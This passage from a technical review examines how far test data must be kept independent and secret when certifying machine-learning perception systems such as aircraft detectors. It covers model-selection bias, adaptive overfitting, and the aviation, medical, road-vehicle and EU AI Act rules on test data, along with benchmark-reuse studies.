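| Neighbouring frames | No | Yes, if the flights are separate |
| Shared locations | No | Only if the places differ too |
| Choosing models by test score | Yes, if it covers the scores | No |
| Engineers' memory of failures | Yes | No |

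Secrecy and separate collection therefore cannot replace each other. The 2020 Bosch paper by Willers and colleagues partly obscures this. For SC-7, its summary of remedies lists only rules for dividing the data, which do not address repeated testing. A footnote covers repeated testing by requiring that the final evaluation set remain unseen until final testing.

A later Bosch paper, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), gives the point more prominence. It expands the nine concerns to fourteen and renames this one "leakage in the development cycle". It proposes a hold-out set that developers never receive, but adds that even a withheld set leaks information if its keepers report a score for one model after another, as the organisers of machine-learning competitions do.

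Neither Bosch paper measures how much any of these routes distorts a score. The manuscript classifier described earlier gives some idea of how much shared sources can distort one, since its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points on unfamiliar manuscripts. That is one model on one task, and the gap might be much smaller for a well-divided aircraft data set.

### The bias from picking the best of fifty

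We can calculate the effect of choosing a detector by its score. Suppose a developer tests fifty detectors on the same n = 1,000 images, each containing one aircraft, and that every detector has a true miss rate p of 5% and makes errors independently of the others.

Each detector misses 50 aircraft on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1−p)) = √47.5, or about 6.9 aircraft (0.69 percentage points). The lowest of fifty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations below the mean, so the luckiest detector should miss about 50 − 2.25 × 6.9 ≈ 34.5 aircraft. The exact distribution is binomial, which is slightly skewed and gives about 35. The luckiest detector therefore appears to miss 3.5% of aircraft, although it is no better than the others.

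A direct calculation gives the same result. A single detector of this kind has a 1.4% chance of missing 35 aircraft or fewer. The chance that at least one of fifty does so is 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%.

A bias of 1.5 points can decide whether a detector is certified. Suppose the requirement is a miss rate of at most 4%, which none of the fifty detectors meets. A detector picked in advance would have about an 8% chance of appearing to meet it on 1,000 images. If the developer may present whichever detector scored best on those images, the chance rises to 98.5%. On a fresh set of 1,000 images, that detector's chance of passing drops back to 8%.

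The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of images, so with 4,000 images the best of fifty models would appear to miss about 4.2%. Trying more models raises the bias only slowly. In the normal approximation, the expected bias is at most √(2 ln k) standard deviations for k models, so going from 50 models to 2,500 raises this limit by a factor of 1.4.

The bias is usually smaller than this because real candidates resemble one another, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows. Detectors trained on the same images tend to miss the same aircraft, so much of the luck in their scores is shared and does not affect which one scores best. If the correlation between any two detectors' scores is 0.75, the standard deviation of the unshared part is half that of the whole score, which halves the bias to about 0.75 points.

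The developer in this example has lost nothing by choosing the luckiest detector, since all fifty are equally good. Citing other research, Abrecht and colleagues similarly write that leakage of this kind need not lead to the wrong choice of model but can still make the performance estimate unreliable. A data set can therefore still be good enough for a developer, who mainly needs to know which model is better, when it is no longer good enough for a certifier, who needs to know how often the chosen model fails.

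### Why feedback can make the error grow faster

All fifty detectors in the example existed before the test. In practice, a developer builds the next model after seeing how the last one scored, which weakens the guarantee far more than testing the same number of models built in advance.

For k models fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error described earlier, where δ is the accepted risk of a larger error:

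ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

The number of models appears only inside a logarithm because k models multiply the risk of a large error by at most k, while each additional image shrinks that risk by a constant factor. A modest number of extra images therefore offsets the risk added by many extra models. Statisticians expect this √(log k / n) growth, where n is the number of images, when nobody looks at the scores along the way.

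With feedback, the calculation has to cover every model the developer might have built, including those that other scores would have led to. On n images, the first model can miss anywhere from 0 to n, which gives n + 1 possible scores. There are therefore up to n + 1 possible second models, and up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible k-th models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* uses this count. Its logarithm is (k − 1)·ln(n + 1), so the number of models is now outside the logarithm, and the error limit grows like √(k/n), apart from a factor that depends on log n.

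When feedback from a test set is less detailed, there are fewer possible histories of results, but even a pass or fail leaks information about the test set. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a system that automatically tests each new version of a model, and considers a developer who learns only whether each version passed. After H tests there are 2^H possible histories, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them.

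The difference affects how many images are needed. The table shows the number needed with fifty models to have 95% confidence that every measured miss rate is within 2 percentage points of the true one.

| What the developer learns between models | Test images needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because all fifty are fixed in advance | 9,500 |
| Pass or fail, on one reused set | 48,000 |
| The exact score, on one reused set | 840,000 |
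| The exact score, with a new set for every model | 475,000 in total |

The last row uses the formula for fresh sets from *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019). In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues call collecting fresh samples the "textbook" advice and note that it is often prohibitively expensive. By this simple counting argument, though, fifty fresh sets would still need fewer examples in total than one reused set with the same guarantee. A later section covers cleverer ways of answering the developer's queries, which reduce these numbers.

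An example with coin flips shows that large errors can occur, which the large number of possible histories does not prove by itself. Suppose the correct answers to a yes-or-no question are coin flips, so that no model can be right more than half the time on new images. A developer submits 50 models that answer at random and learns each one's score on 1,000 images. The best model scores about 54%.

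The developer now reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50% and lets all fifty vote. Each model then scores slightly above 50% on the test set, by an average of 1.3 percentage points, and voting adds these small advantages together. The combined model scores about 57% on the test set and 50% on new images. With 500 models, the best single one would score about 55% on the test set and the vote about 71%. For k models and n test images, the gain from luck grows as √(log k / n) when the developer picks the best model and as √(k/n) when the models vote, even though only the final model depended on earlier results.

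*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) calls such a sequence of models an attack, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* compares it to ensembling, the common practice of combining several models into one. Dwork and colleagues give a version with a linear model. An analyst has n samples of d attributes, all pure noise, and checks only whether each attribute's average is positive or negative. Combining the attributes according to these signs produces an apparent effect of √(2d/(πn)), although the true effect is zero.

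Few developers set out to do this. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* cites replication studies in which the best models on heavily reused public benchmarks did reasonably well on new test sets. The safety engineers' argument, however, requires only that the worst case be possible. A certifier who tests once on a hidden set can use the simple formula for the margin of error without knowing how the developer worked, but one who allows feedback can't use that formula and has to rely on an estimate of how developers usually behave.

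### Why AMLAS keeps verification data secret

Hawkins and colleagues argue for hiding the verification data from developers because seeing it can affect the model itself as well as its score. A developer can add almost any single failure to the training data and find a model that avoids it, but that does not make the model robust to the general class of failure. They warn that a development team that can see the verification data is likely to adopt techniques that "circumvent specific samples" instead of working on generalisation.

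The stop-sign example of Paterson and colleagues shows why a developer might be tempted to tune a model to a known test set. It describes operating conditions by six features: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign. Each has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations. A verification set of a few thousand images, even if spread evenly, has only one or two images of each combination. A developer who knew which images were in the set could repair the detector for those and leave its other weaknesses alone. Keeping the set hidden means the developer has to prepare for all the conditions.

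This reasoning assumes that the easiest way to pass an unseen test is to solve the general problem. That is plausible if the test set samples the conditions widely and the developer gets few attempts. It is less plausible if the developer can guess what the set contains, for example because the same test team always uses the same three airfields.

Keeping the test set secret also preserves the value of cases chosen to break the model. Hawkins and colleagues mention a car using its high beam in fog on a rainy day, with ice on the road and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. This situation is within the operating conditions, but a development set that represents normal driving is unlikely to include it. Paterson and colleagues ask domain experts which combinations have troubled human drivers or earlier autonomous systems, and add those to the test set. A developer who received this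 list would train the model to handle those cases.

The instruction covers more than the images. Hawkins and colleagues want "information concerning verification data" hidden from developers, which would include a description of the failures. But AMLAS is iterative, and they also say that verification may reveal conditions under which the model is unsafe and send the team back to collect data or retrain. Paterson and colleagues likewise propose to analyse those conditions and gather more data. A developer cannot act on a failure without learning something about it, so each return to development makes the verification set less secret.

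### How much independence is enough

AMLAS requires verification to be "sufficiently independent" of development, and it requires a log of the measures that kept the verification data from the development team. The argument for the model's safety must include a separate claim that verification was independent, with the log as evidence.

The rule that independence should grow with the model's criticality appears only in a note. It makes practical sense because separate teams and duplicate data collection cost money whatever the model does, while the harm from a wrongly favourable result depends on the model's use. A wrongly certified aircraft detector could contribute to a mid-air collision, whereas a wrongly certified program for sorting holiday photographs would do little damage.

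The note sets no thresholds, so two companies with equally critical models could reach different conclusions about whether a separate team is enough. The company also writes the log of what it did to prevent leaks, so a certifier who doubts the company has little reason to trust the log. Both problems favour an outside organisation for the most critical models, even where one is not statistically necessary.

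### Xwing's framework and its own experiment

Gariel and colleagues also prefer an independently collected certification set, but their reason is to "minimize data dependence", not to prevent cheating. Another organisation will probably collect data at different airfields, on different dates and with different target aircraft, which removes many accidental similarities to the developer's data.

Their minimum requirement, that the two sets come from separate flights, keeps neighbouring frames from being split between them. It is weaker than the Bosch advice to change both days and locations, because two flights over one valley on the same afternoon would satisfy it. The callsigns in the team's records would also let a certifier check whether the same aircraft appears in both sets.

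Gariel and colleagues also want a way to verify that none of the certification images were used in training. They made their training exactly repeatable, so a certifier could rerun it on the declared images and compare the result with the submitted model. A match would show that no undeclared image had been used in that training run.

The audit has two gaps. First, the Xwing detector started from parameters already trained on COCO, a public image collection, so the certifier would also have to check that earlier training. Second, an exact rerun reproduces the developer's choices but doesn't show why the developer made them, so it would still match if an engineer had picked the network design after seeing certification scores.

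Gariel and colleagues also suggest that explaining a model's failures on the certification set during certification may help in understanding its weaknesses. Such an explanation is useful to the certifier, but if it reaches the developer before a second attempt, it reveals part of the test.

Their own experiment shows how much a reader needs to know before relying on a test result. The average precision of 79% came from a split into 724 training and 379 test images. For the analysis by distance, the team "gathered 379 images from a series of encounters". The paper does not say whether these are the same 379 images. The identical number makes that likely, but "gathered" could also mean that the team collected a separate set.

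If the 379 images are the original test images, the analysis by distance reuses the same sample and does not independently confirm the 79%. The test images would also come in groups from the same encounters. Suppose there were 20 encounters with about 19 images each, and the correlation between errors within an encounter was 0.5. The usual correction divides the number of images by 1 + (19 − 1) × 0.5 = 10, which leaves the equivalent of about 38 independent images. The margin of error for a miss rate would then be roughly 22 percentage points instead of 7. If the 379 images are a separate collection, the same doubt applies to the distance results, and the paper does not describe how the original test images were grouped.

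The paper does not report whether the team kept whole flights together when it split the data. If the labelled images were successive frames and the team divided them at random in these proportions, about 88% of the test frames would have had an immediate neighbour in the training set. The 79% could then mostly measure how well the detector recognised encounters from its training data. If the team split by flight, the figure is much better evidence. The images carry labels for their place in the video sequence, so either split was possible.

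These doubts apply less to the finding that the detector does better on near aircraft, because the team expected it and larger objects are generally easier to detect. The size of the difference is much less certain, because the 379 images cover four distance bands, an average of about 95 per band, and even 95 independent images leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on a miss rate.

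The detector was only a demonstration, so none of this counts against the framework. But a certifier who received the same result in an application for certification would first have to ask which flights supplied each set, how many encounters the test images came from, and how often the developers had looked at the score.

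## What aviation, medical, road-vehicle and EU rules require of test data

A certifier can ask which flights supplied a developer's test images, but the question has more force if a rule obliges the developer to answer it. Regulators do ask for "independent" test data. That word can stand for four different demands:

- The data sets are disjoint, so that no image appears in both training and test data.
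- The test data is separately collected, for example on other flights or with other cameras.
- A separate team holds the test set and runs the test.
- The certifier supplies the test data.

The public texts discussed below differ mainly in how much they call for beyond disjoint data. Shuffling the frames of one flight and splitting them in two gives a developer only disjoint sets. Sending a second crew to another airfield provides separately collected data, but the developer's engineers can still open every image. None of the texts requires a certifier to supply a hidden test set.

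### EASA's process for building a model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which work with a person as a team. Like the Xwing framework, it excludes models that keep learning in operation. EASA says the paper is not yet definitive guidance. Applicants can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist, and EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

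Aviation engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements running down the left side and tests up the right. EASA turns this into a W, in which the applicant verifies the model once after training and again after engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware. The applicant writes the requirements, collects and divides the data, and trains and compares candidate models before using the test set for the first verification. It uses the test set again for the second.

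Using the same images for both checks does little harm, because the second check compares the converted detector with the original. If both find and miss the same aircraft, the conversion has probably not changed the detector, and any luck in the choice of images affects both versions equally. Reusing the images would do more harm if engineers compressed the model in ten ways and kept the version with the best test score. EASA partly guards against this by assigning any optimisation that may change the model's behaviour to the training and validation step, where engineers can compare versions on validation data.

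### How independent EASA's test set has to be

EASA asks for separate training, validation and test sets that meet the applicant's own requirements for independence. Its glossary defines two sets as independent when they share no data and have "a certain level of statistical independence", but does not specify the level. For safety-related applications, its guidance on compliance explains independence more narrowly, as the test set sharing no data points with the training or validation set.

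A random split of successive video frames, which the Xwing paper does not rule out, would meet the compliance advice's narrower description but not the glossary's. An applicant could cite the advice to defend such a split, and a certifier could cite the glossary against it. Applicants would do better to settle this early by stating in their data requirements that all frames from one encounter must stay in one set.

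For less critical applications, EASA would consider an "acceptable ratio of common data" between the test set and the others, but it gives no figure. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test images also appear in the training set, and a detector misses none of the aircraft in those but 10% of the aircraft in the other 800. Its measured miss rate is 8%. Tolerating the overlap has little benefit, because an applicant who knows which images overlap can leave them out, which restores the estimate of 10% and widens the margin of error only from 4.3 to 4.8 percentage points.

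The concept paper does not require the three sets to be collected separately. The applicant gathers data from suitable sources and divides it into the three sets as the last step of data management, so all three may come from the same flights. EASA does list reliance on a single source as a cause of error in data, and it allows applicants to obtain data from outside suppliers under contract. It also prefers real data for the test set where possible, with synthetic data for conditions such as the limits of the flight envelope. Gariel and colleagues are stricter and insist on separate flights for the certification set.

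EASA also uses "independence" in a second sense, which concerns people. In assurance work, it means separating responsibilities so that an evaluation is objective, for example by not leaving the validation of a requirement solely to the person who wrote it. Quality assurance must also have the required level of independence. But the objectives for the test set are all addressed to the applicant, and they do not require it to hide the images from its developers. AMLAS calls for the test data to be hidden from developers and for a log of the measures used to keep it hidden.

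EASA asks applicants to keep the data sets for the final model under version control and to trace every item back to its source. A certifier could use these records to check whether the data sets share flights or aircraft. But neither the records nor a rerun of Xwing's training would let the certifier find out why engineers made their choices.

An applicant who buys a trained model needs to assemble only a test set, and EASA lets the applicant rely on the seller's documentation for much of the evidence about training. The buyer and seller will usually have collected their data separately, which is an advantage. However, the buyer may be unable to check whether its test images, especially public ones, were in the seller's training data.

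### What may change after a disappointing test

If the test exposes a weakness, EASA expects the applicant to return to the data or the training settings, and warns that doing so "may invalidate the test data set" and require a new one. EASA does not specify when a new set is needed. Even a pass or fail result reveals some information about the test data, so the cautious reading is that any change made in response to the test requires new test data.

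EASA also encourages developers to learn from some kinds of testing. To check robustness, an applicant may use optimisation software to search for small changes to an input that make the model fail, then add the altered inputs to its data and retrain. This repair loop, described earlier, is good practice as long as nobody later counts success on the same inputs as evidence that the model is robust.

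An applicant may narrow the claim instead of improving the model. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its machine-learning component, which may be smaller. If a detector works badly in snow, the applicant can exclude snow from the component's ODD. EASA wants requirements for monitoring the component's ODD, so the system could recognise snow and warn the pilot.

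Steep banks are harder to exclude because the other aircraft is the one banking, and a monitor could recognise the bank only after something had detected that aircraft. The developer would therefore have to repair the detector or add another sensor.

Narrowing the ODD after a test also creates a statistical problem, because some conditions look bad by chance. An applicant who drops the five worst of 100 conditions and recalculates the miss rate on the remaining images will get a figure that is slightly too low, even if the detector is equally good in all 100. A new test on the narrower ODD removes this bias.

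### Why EASA depends on test data

In principle, an applicant could predict performance on new images from the training results. EASA asks for "generalisation bounds", which limit the gap between the error measured during development and the error in operation. One of the bounds it prints depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of examples that a family of models could label in every possible way. With n training examples, the gap is less than

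√((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n),

except with probability δ. Suppose the VC dimension is one million, which is modest for a neural network. Even with 100 million training images, the bound is about 23 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for one fixed model from only 35 independent test images.

EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. It therefore also allows bounds derived from the test set, which don't depend on the model's complexity but, as EASA notes, require a large test set. These bounds are reliable only to the extent that the test set is independent, so the loose wording on shared flights matters more than it would if EASA had another strong source of evidence.

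The test set also has to cover the whole ODD. One method EASA describes is to divide each operating parameter into ranges, which splits the domain into boxes, and count the data points in each box. Ten parameters with five ranges each would make almost 9.8 million boxes, far too many to fill with flight data. When the applicant checks that verification is complete, EASA asks for performance results that cover all pairs of parameters. The same ten parameters have only 1,125 pairs of ranges. But a test set that covers every pair can still miss combinations of three conditions. For example, it can include steep banks over water, steep banks at dusk and water at dusk, but no steep banks over water at dusk.

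EASA left many of the practical details to a research project on approving machine-learning applications, known as MLEAP. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran the two-year project. They tried methods on three applications: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft surfaces, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

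The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that influence whether a data set is complete and representative. No method the team tested could isolate even a few of these factors, and every method needed careful analysis by experts. Some methods were still useful for organising an assessment, but an applicant can't rely on a program alone to certify that its test set is complete. The report's views do not bind EASA.

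The MLEAP Consortium recommends using the operational design domain (ODD) to specify, before training, what data is needed, and then using the trained model to find biases and gaps in the data set. Both methods are sensible for training and validation data, but only the ODD is safe to use for the final test set, because a test set that the applicant has adjusted in response to a model's errors is no longer independent of that model.

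### From guidance to binding rules in aviation

EASA has started to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a draft for comment, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the draft as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article about the proposal, EASA says that organisations will have to ensure "independence between data sets", traceability and data that represents the operating conditions. "Independence" here could mean disjoint files, separate flights or something stricter. If the final specifications keep the concept paper's two descriptions of independence, applicants and certifiers will still be able to disagree about random splits once the rules are binding.

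EASA's proposal is general and does not yet connect to the existing rules for particular parts of aviation. EASA told Halldale that a second proposal would make that connection, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the year for it. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of 10 September 2026, the agency was still moving toward domain-specific requirements.

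EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate without a person present.

That September, EASA (2026) also presented a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities with a list of questions it suggests they ask: how an applicant selected and protected its data sets, what test evidence the authority needs to see, and which parts may need independent assessment. An authority could use the last question to ask for an outside test. EASA offers the list as a starting point for discussion and does not say when independent assessment would be necessary.

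EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, and its American counterpart SAE are jointly writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to accompany the rules. EASA expects to refine its advice on data quality as this work progresses. EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Separate documents with supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027. Until the rules and the standard are final, the developer of an aircraft detector has to agree the details of its test data with EASA for each project.

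### Medical devices

Medical regulators describe the sources of dependence more precisely. In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice, and IMDRF issued an international version in 2025. Under one principle, training and test sets should be "appropriately independent", and developers should consider and address dependence arising from patients, data acquisition and sites.

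Suppose a hospital takes two chest X-rays of the same patient and a developer puts one in each set. The sets share no images, so they would satisfy the narrow description in EASA's compliance advice. Under the medical principle, the developer also has to account for the shared patient. For an aircraft detector, the equivalent sources of dependence would be the encounter, the camera and the airfield. However, the principle does not always require data from another hospital, and the medical principles are not binding law.

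The FDA has given more specific advice on reusing test data for one group of products, software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. In its guidance on premarket notifications for computer-assisted detection devices, first published in 2012 and revised in 2022, the FDA acknowledges that suitable cases are hard to obtain, so a company may ask to reuse test cases if it controls how they are used. The FDA suggests drawing the cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time, removing those made with outdated equipment, and limiting how often each case is used.

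The same guidance calls for a "firewall" between the people who assess the device for the regulator and everyone else, especially the algorithm's developers. Only summary results may cross it, and the company should log who uses the data and why. In effect, a separate team within the company does the assessment and keeps both the images and the individual cases secret. EASA's concept paper has nothing as strict for the test set.

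Summary results still carry some information. Suppose a company tests three versions of a device on the same 1,000 cases, and the developers learn only whether each version passed. The counting argument described earlier gives a 95% margin of error of 5.4 percentage points for all three versions together, compared with 4.3 for a single version. The wider margin may be acceptable when new cases are scarce. If the developers could see which cases each version had missed, the margin would no longer hold.

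The company, not the FDA, normally supplies the test cases. It collects them itself or pays someone else to, then submits the results. An FDA reviewer can question how the firewall worked but has to rely largely on the company's records, as a certifier reading an AMLAS log does.

### Road vehicles

The two most relevant documents for cars come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, for example when a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual pose. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI in road vehicles more directly, including the risk from outputs that are not good enough. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

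ISO sells the full texts. Its public summaries describe each document's scope but contain no rule on separating training from test data, so they don't show which of the four demands a car maker has to meet.

ISO 21448 distinguishes between known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Developers can test the known ones directly but need other ways to look for the unknown ones. One way is to have different people collect the test data, even where no rule requires it.

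### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines validation and testing data. It uses "validation data" in the machine-learning sense and allows the validation set to be separate or part of the training data. Testing data is used for an "independent evaluation" to confirm the system's expected performance before it goes on the market.

The Act does not define "independent" here. A sensible reading requires at least disjoint sets, since it would be hard to call an evaluation independent if the test images had also been used for training. The definition does not mention separate flights, separate teams or secrecy. For high-risk systems, the Act also requires all three sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

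Notified bodies, the organisations that EU countries authorise to assess products, have stronger powers. Where relevant to its task, a notified body must get full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. Among the texts discussed here, this duty comes closest to requiring a certifier to run its own test.

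With access to the provider's data, a notified body could search for duplicates and shared sources, but it could not restore the independence of a test set the developers had already studied. The duty to run its own tests is more promising because the body could collect new images for them, but the Act does not require it to use new data or to keep the data secret. The duty also applies only if the body is dissatisfied with the provider's tests, and a high score on a compromised test set might satisfy it.

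For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the provider checks its own compliance without a notified body. Third-party assessment matters more for products that already need it under other EU laws, including many medical devices. Aircraft and cars follow their own safety rules, and the EU is to add the Act's requirements to those rules. NPA 2025-07 starts that process for aviation.

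The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The regimes compared

In the table, "no" means that the text makes no such demand. A regulator may still ask for more in an individual case.

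| Regime | Disjoint data | Separately collected data | Separate team | Data supplied by the certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, concept paper Issue 02 (guidance) | Yes, though some overlap may be acceptable at low criticality | No | Not for holding the test set | No |
| NPA 2025-07 (proposal), as EASA described it to Halldale | Yes, as "independence between data sets" | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
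| Good machine learning practice (guiding principles) | Yes | Not always, but developers must address shared patients, equipment and sites | No | No |
| FDA guidance on computer-assisted detection | Yes | No fixed rule | Yes, behind a firewall, if the company wants to reuse test data | No |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 (public summaries) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
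| EU AI Act (law, high-risk duties postponed) | Implied by "independent evaluation" | No | No | No, but a notified body must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory |

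## The case that reusing a test set does little harm

None of these rules requires a certifier to supply a hidden test set. The record of public benchmarks suggests that developers can reuse test data for years without much harm. A benchmark is a public data set on which researchers compare models. Thousands of people have tuned models on the same few benchmarks, using earlier scores to choose each new model. The worst-case formulas allow very large errors with this kind of reuse, but when researchers checked the old scores against new data, the errors they could trace to reuse were mostly small.

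### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10, with ten classes, and ImageNet, with 1,000, are collections of labelled photographs for testing image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture. By 2019 researchers had competed on both for almost a decade, and many had tuned their models directly on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each benchmark and ran the old models on it.

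They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two graduate students on the team did the work of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the images that showed the right object. This produced 10,000 new test images.

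Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet, the best on the original images | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
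| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment, the best on the original images | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |

### Separating harder images from reuse

A fall of this size looks like proof that researchers had worn out the old test sets, but the new images might simply have been harder. Recht and colleagues split the fall into three parts. Let A(S) be a model's accuracy on the old test set S, and A(D) its accuracy on the whole population D that the old set came from. Let S′ and D′ be the new set and its population. Then

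A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

The first bracket is adaptive overfitting, the second is the difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third is the sampling error in the new test set. With 10,000 images, the sampling error is only about one percentage point either way.

A single model's scores cannot show whether its accuracy fell because of overfitting or because the new images were harder, so the team compared many models. Newer models come after more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so they should have lost the most accuracy if reuse had caused the fall, but they lost the least. Each point of accuracy that a model gained on the original images corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images, and the ranking of models hardly changed. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to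 CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) had found the same pattern in an earlier rebuild of CIFAR-10.

A second experiment showed how easily a collector can accidentally change the difficulty of a test set. The team assembled three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, all correctly labelled. The sets differed only in how many of the workers had picked each image as an example of its class.

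| Average share of workers who picked the image | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of images moved accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the weakest and best neural networks published after AlexNet. It is still unclear why the main new set was harder. Its images had almost the same share of picks as the original images (73% against 71%), so by that measure they should have been equally easy.

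The comparison of old and new models is also slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because harder images alone can make strong models lose less accuracy than weak ones. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill, both on the scale of a normal distribution. If AlexNet, an early network, had not overfitted and the new images were harder by a fixed amount, its fall from 56.5% to 44.0% would imply that PNASNet should fall from 82.9% to 73.7%. PNASNet actually fell to 72.2%. The extra 1.5-point drop could be overfitting, but it could also come from a different spread of difficulty in the new images, and it is only slightly more than sampling error would explain.

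Recht and colleagues could not exclude the possibility that reuse might lower every model's score on new test data by about the same number of points. Newer models would then show no larger drop than older ones. Detecting this effect would require a second test set drawn at random from the same pool of images as the first.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's two hidden sets are such a pair, because the company shuffles each competition's test examples before splitting them. The public part is used for the running leaderboard and the private part for the final result. A random split makes both parts equally hard on average, so a gap between the two scores reflects only reuse and chance. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

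In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores stayed close across the whole range of submissions. The exception was a robot-sensing competition whose organisers had not split the data at random. Competitions with other scoring rules looked similar, though the published data were insufficient to calculate error margins for them.

Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so the team also looked at the top 10% of submissions. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, which drew 24,532 submissions, the leaders' accuracy was around 55%, and they scored about one point higher on the public part of the test set than on the private part. The two parts held about 60,000 and 139,000 examples, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than half a point. In a speech-recognition competition with 24,263 submissions, the leaders did about one point better on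 the private part.

The speech competition shows how far practice can be from the worst case. Its public part had only 3,171 examples. If the entrants had fixed all their models in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of 4.7 points. But they saw exact scores along the way, and the counting argument that allows for this feedback gives a limit above 100 points, which rules out nothing. The actual gap was about one point, and the public scores understated performance.

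A more sensitive analysis did find signs of adaptation. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of its errors would produce a gap as large as the real one. In the four largest accuracy competitions, improbable gaps were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions. This pattern would occur if entrants slowly adapted to the public part of the test set. However, the calculation treats submissions as unrelated, and on large test sets it flags gaps too small to matter.

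Five accuracy competitions had larger gaps. One was the robot competition, another had test data from only seven people, and the other three each had a public or private part of the test set with between 90 and 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues do not count these gaps as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. They tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test examples as protection.

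For the competition with the most submissions, 35,247, Roelofs and colleagues report almost 250,000 public examples in their main text but 696 in their appendix. The discrepancy matters because so small a gap after that many submissions would be remarkable with 696 examples but expected with 250,000. The error bars in the published plot are too small to see, which fits the larger figure.

### Why the damage stays small

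One explanation is that models make many of the same mistakes, so chance affects their test scores in similar ways. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compares 66 ImageNet models, pair by pair, on how often both are right or both are wrong about an image. If their errors were unrelated, models of this accuracy would agree on 62% of images, but they agreed on 85%. All 66 models were right about the same 28% of images, and all 66 were wrong about another 5% or so.

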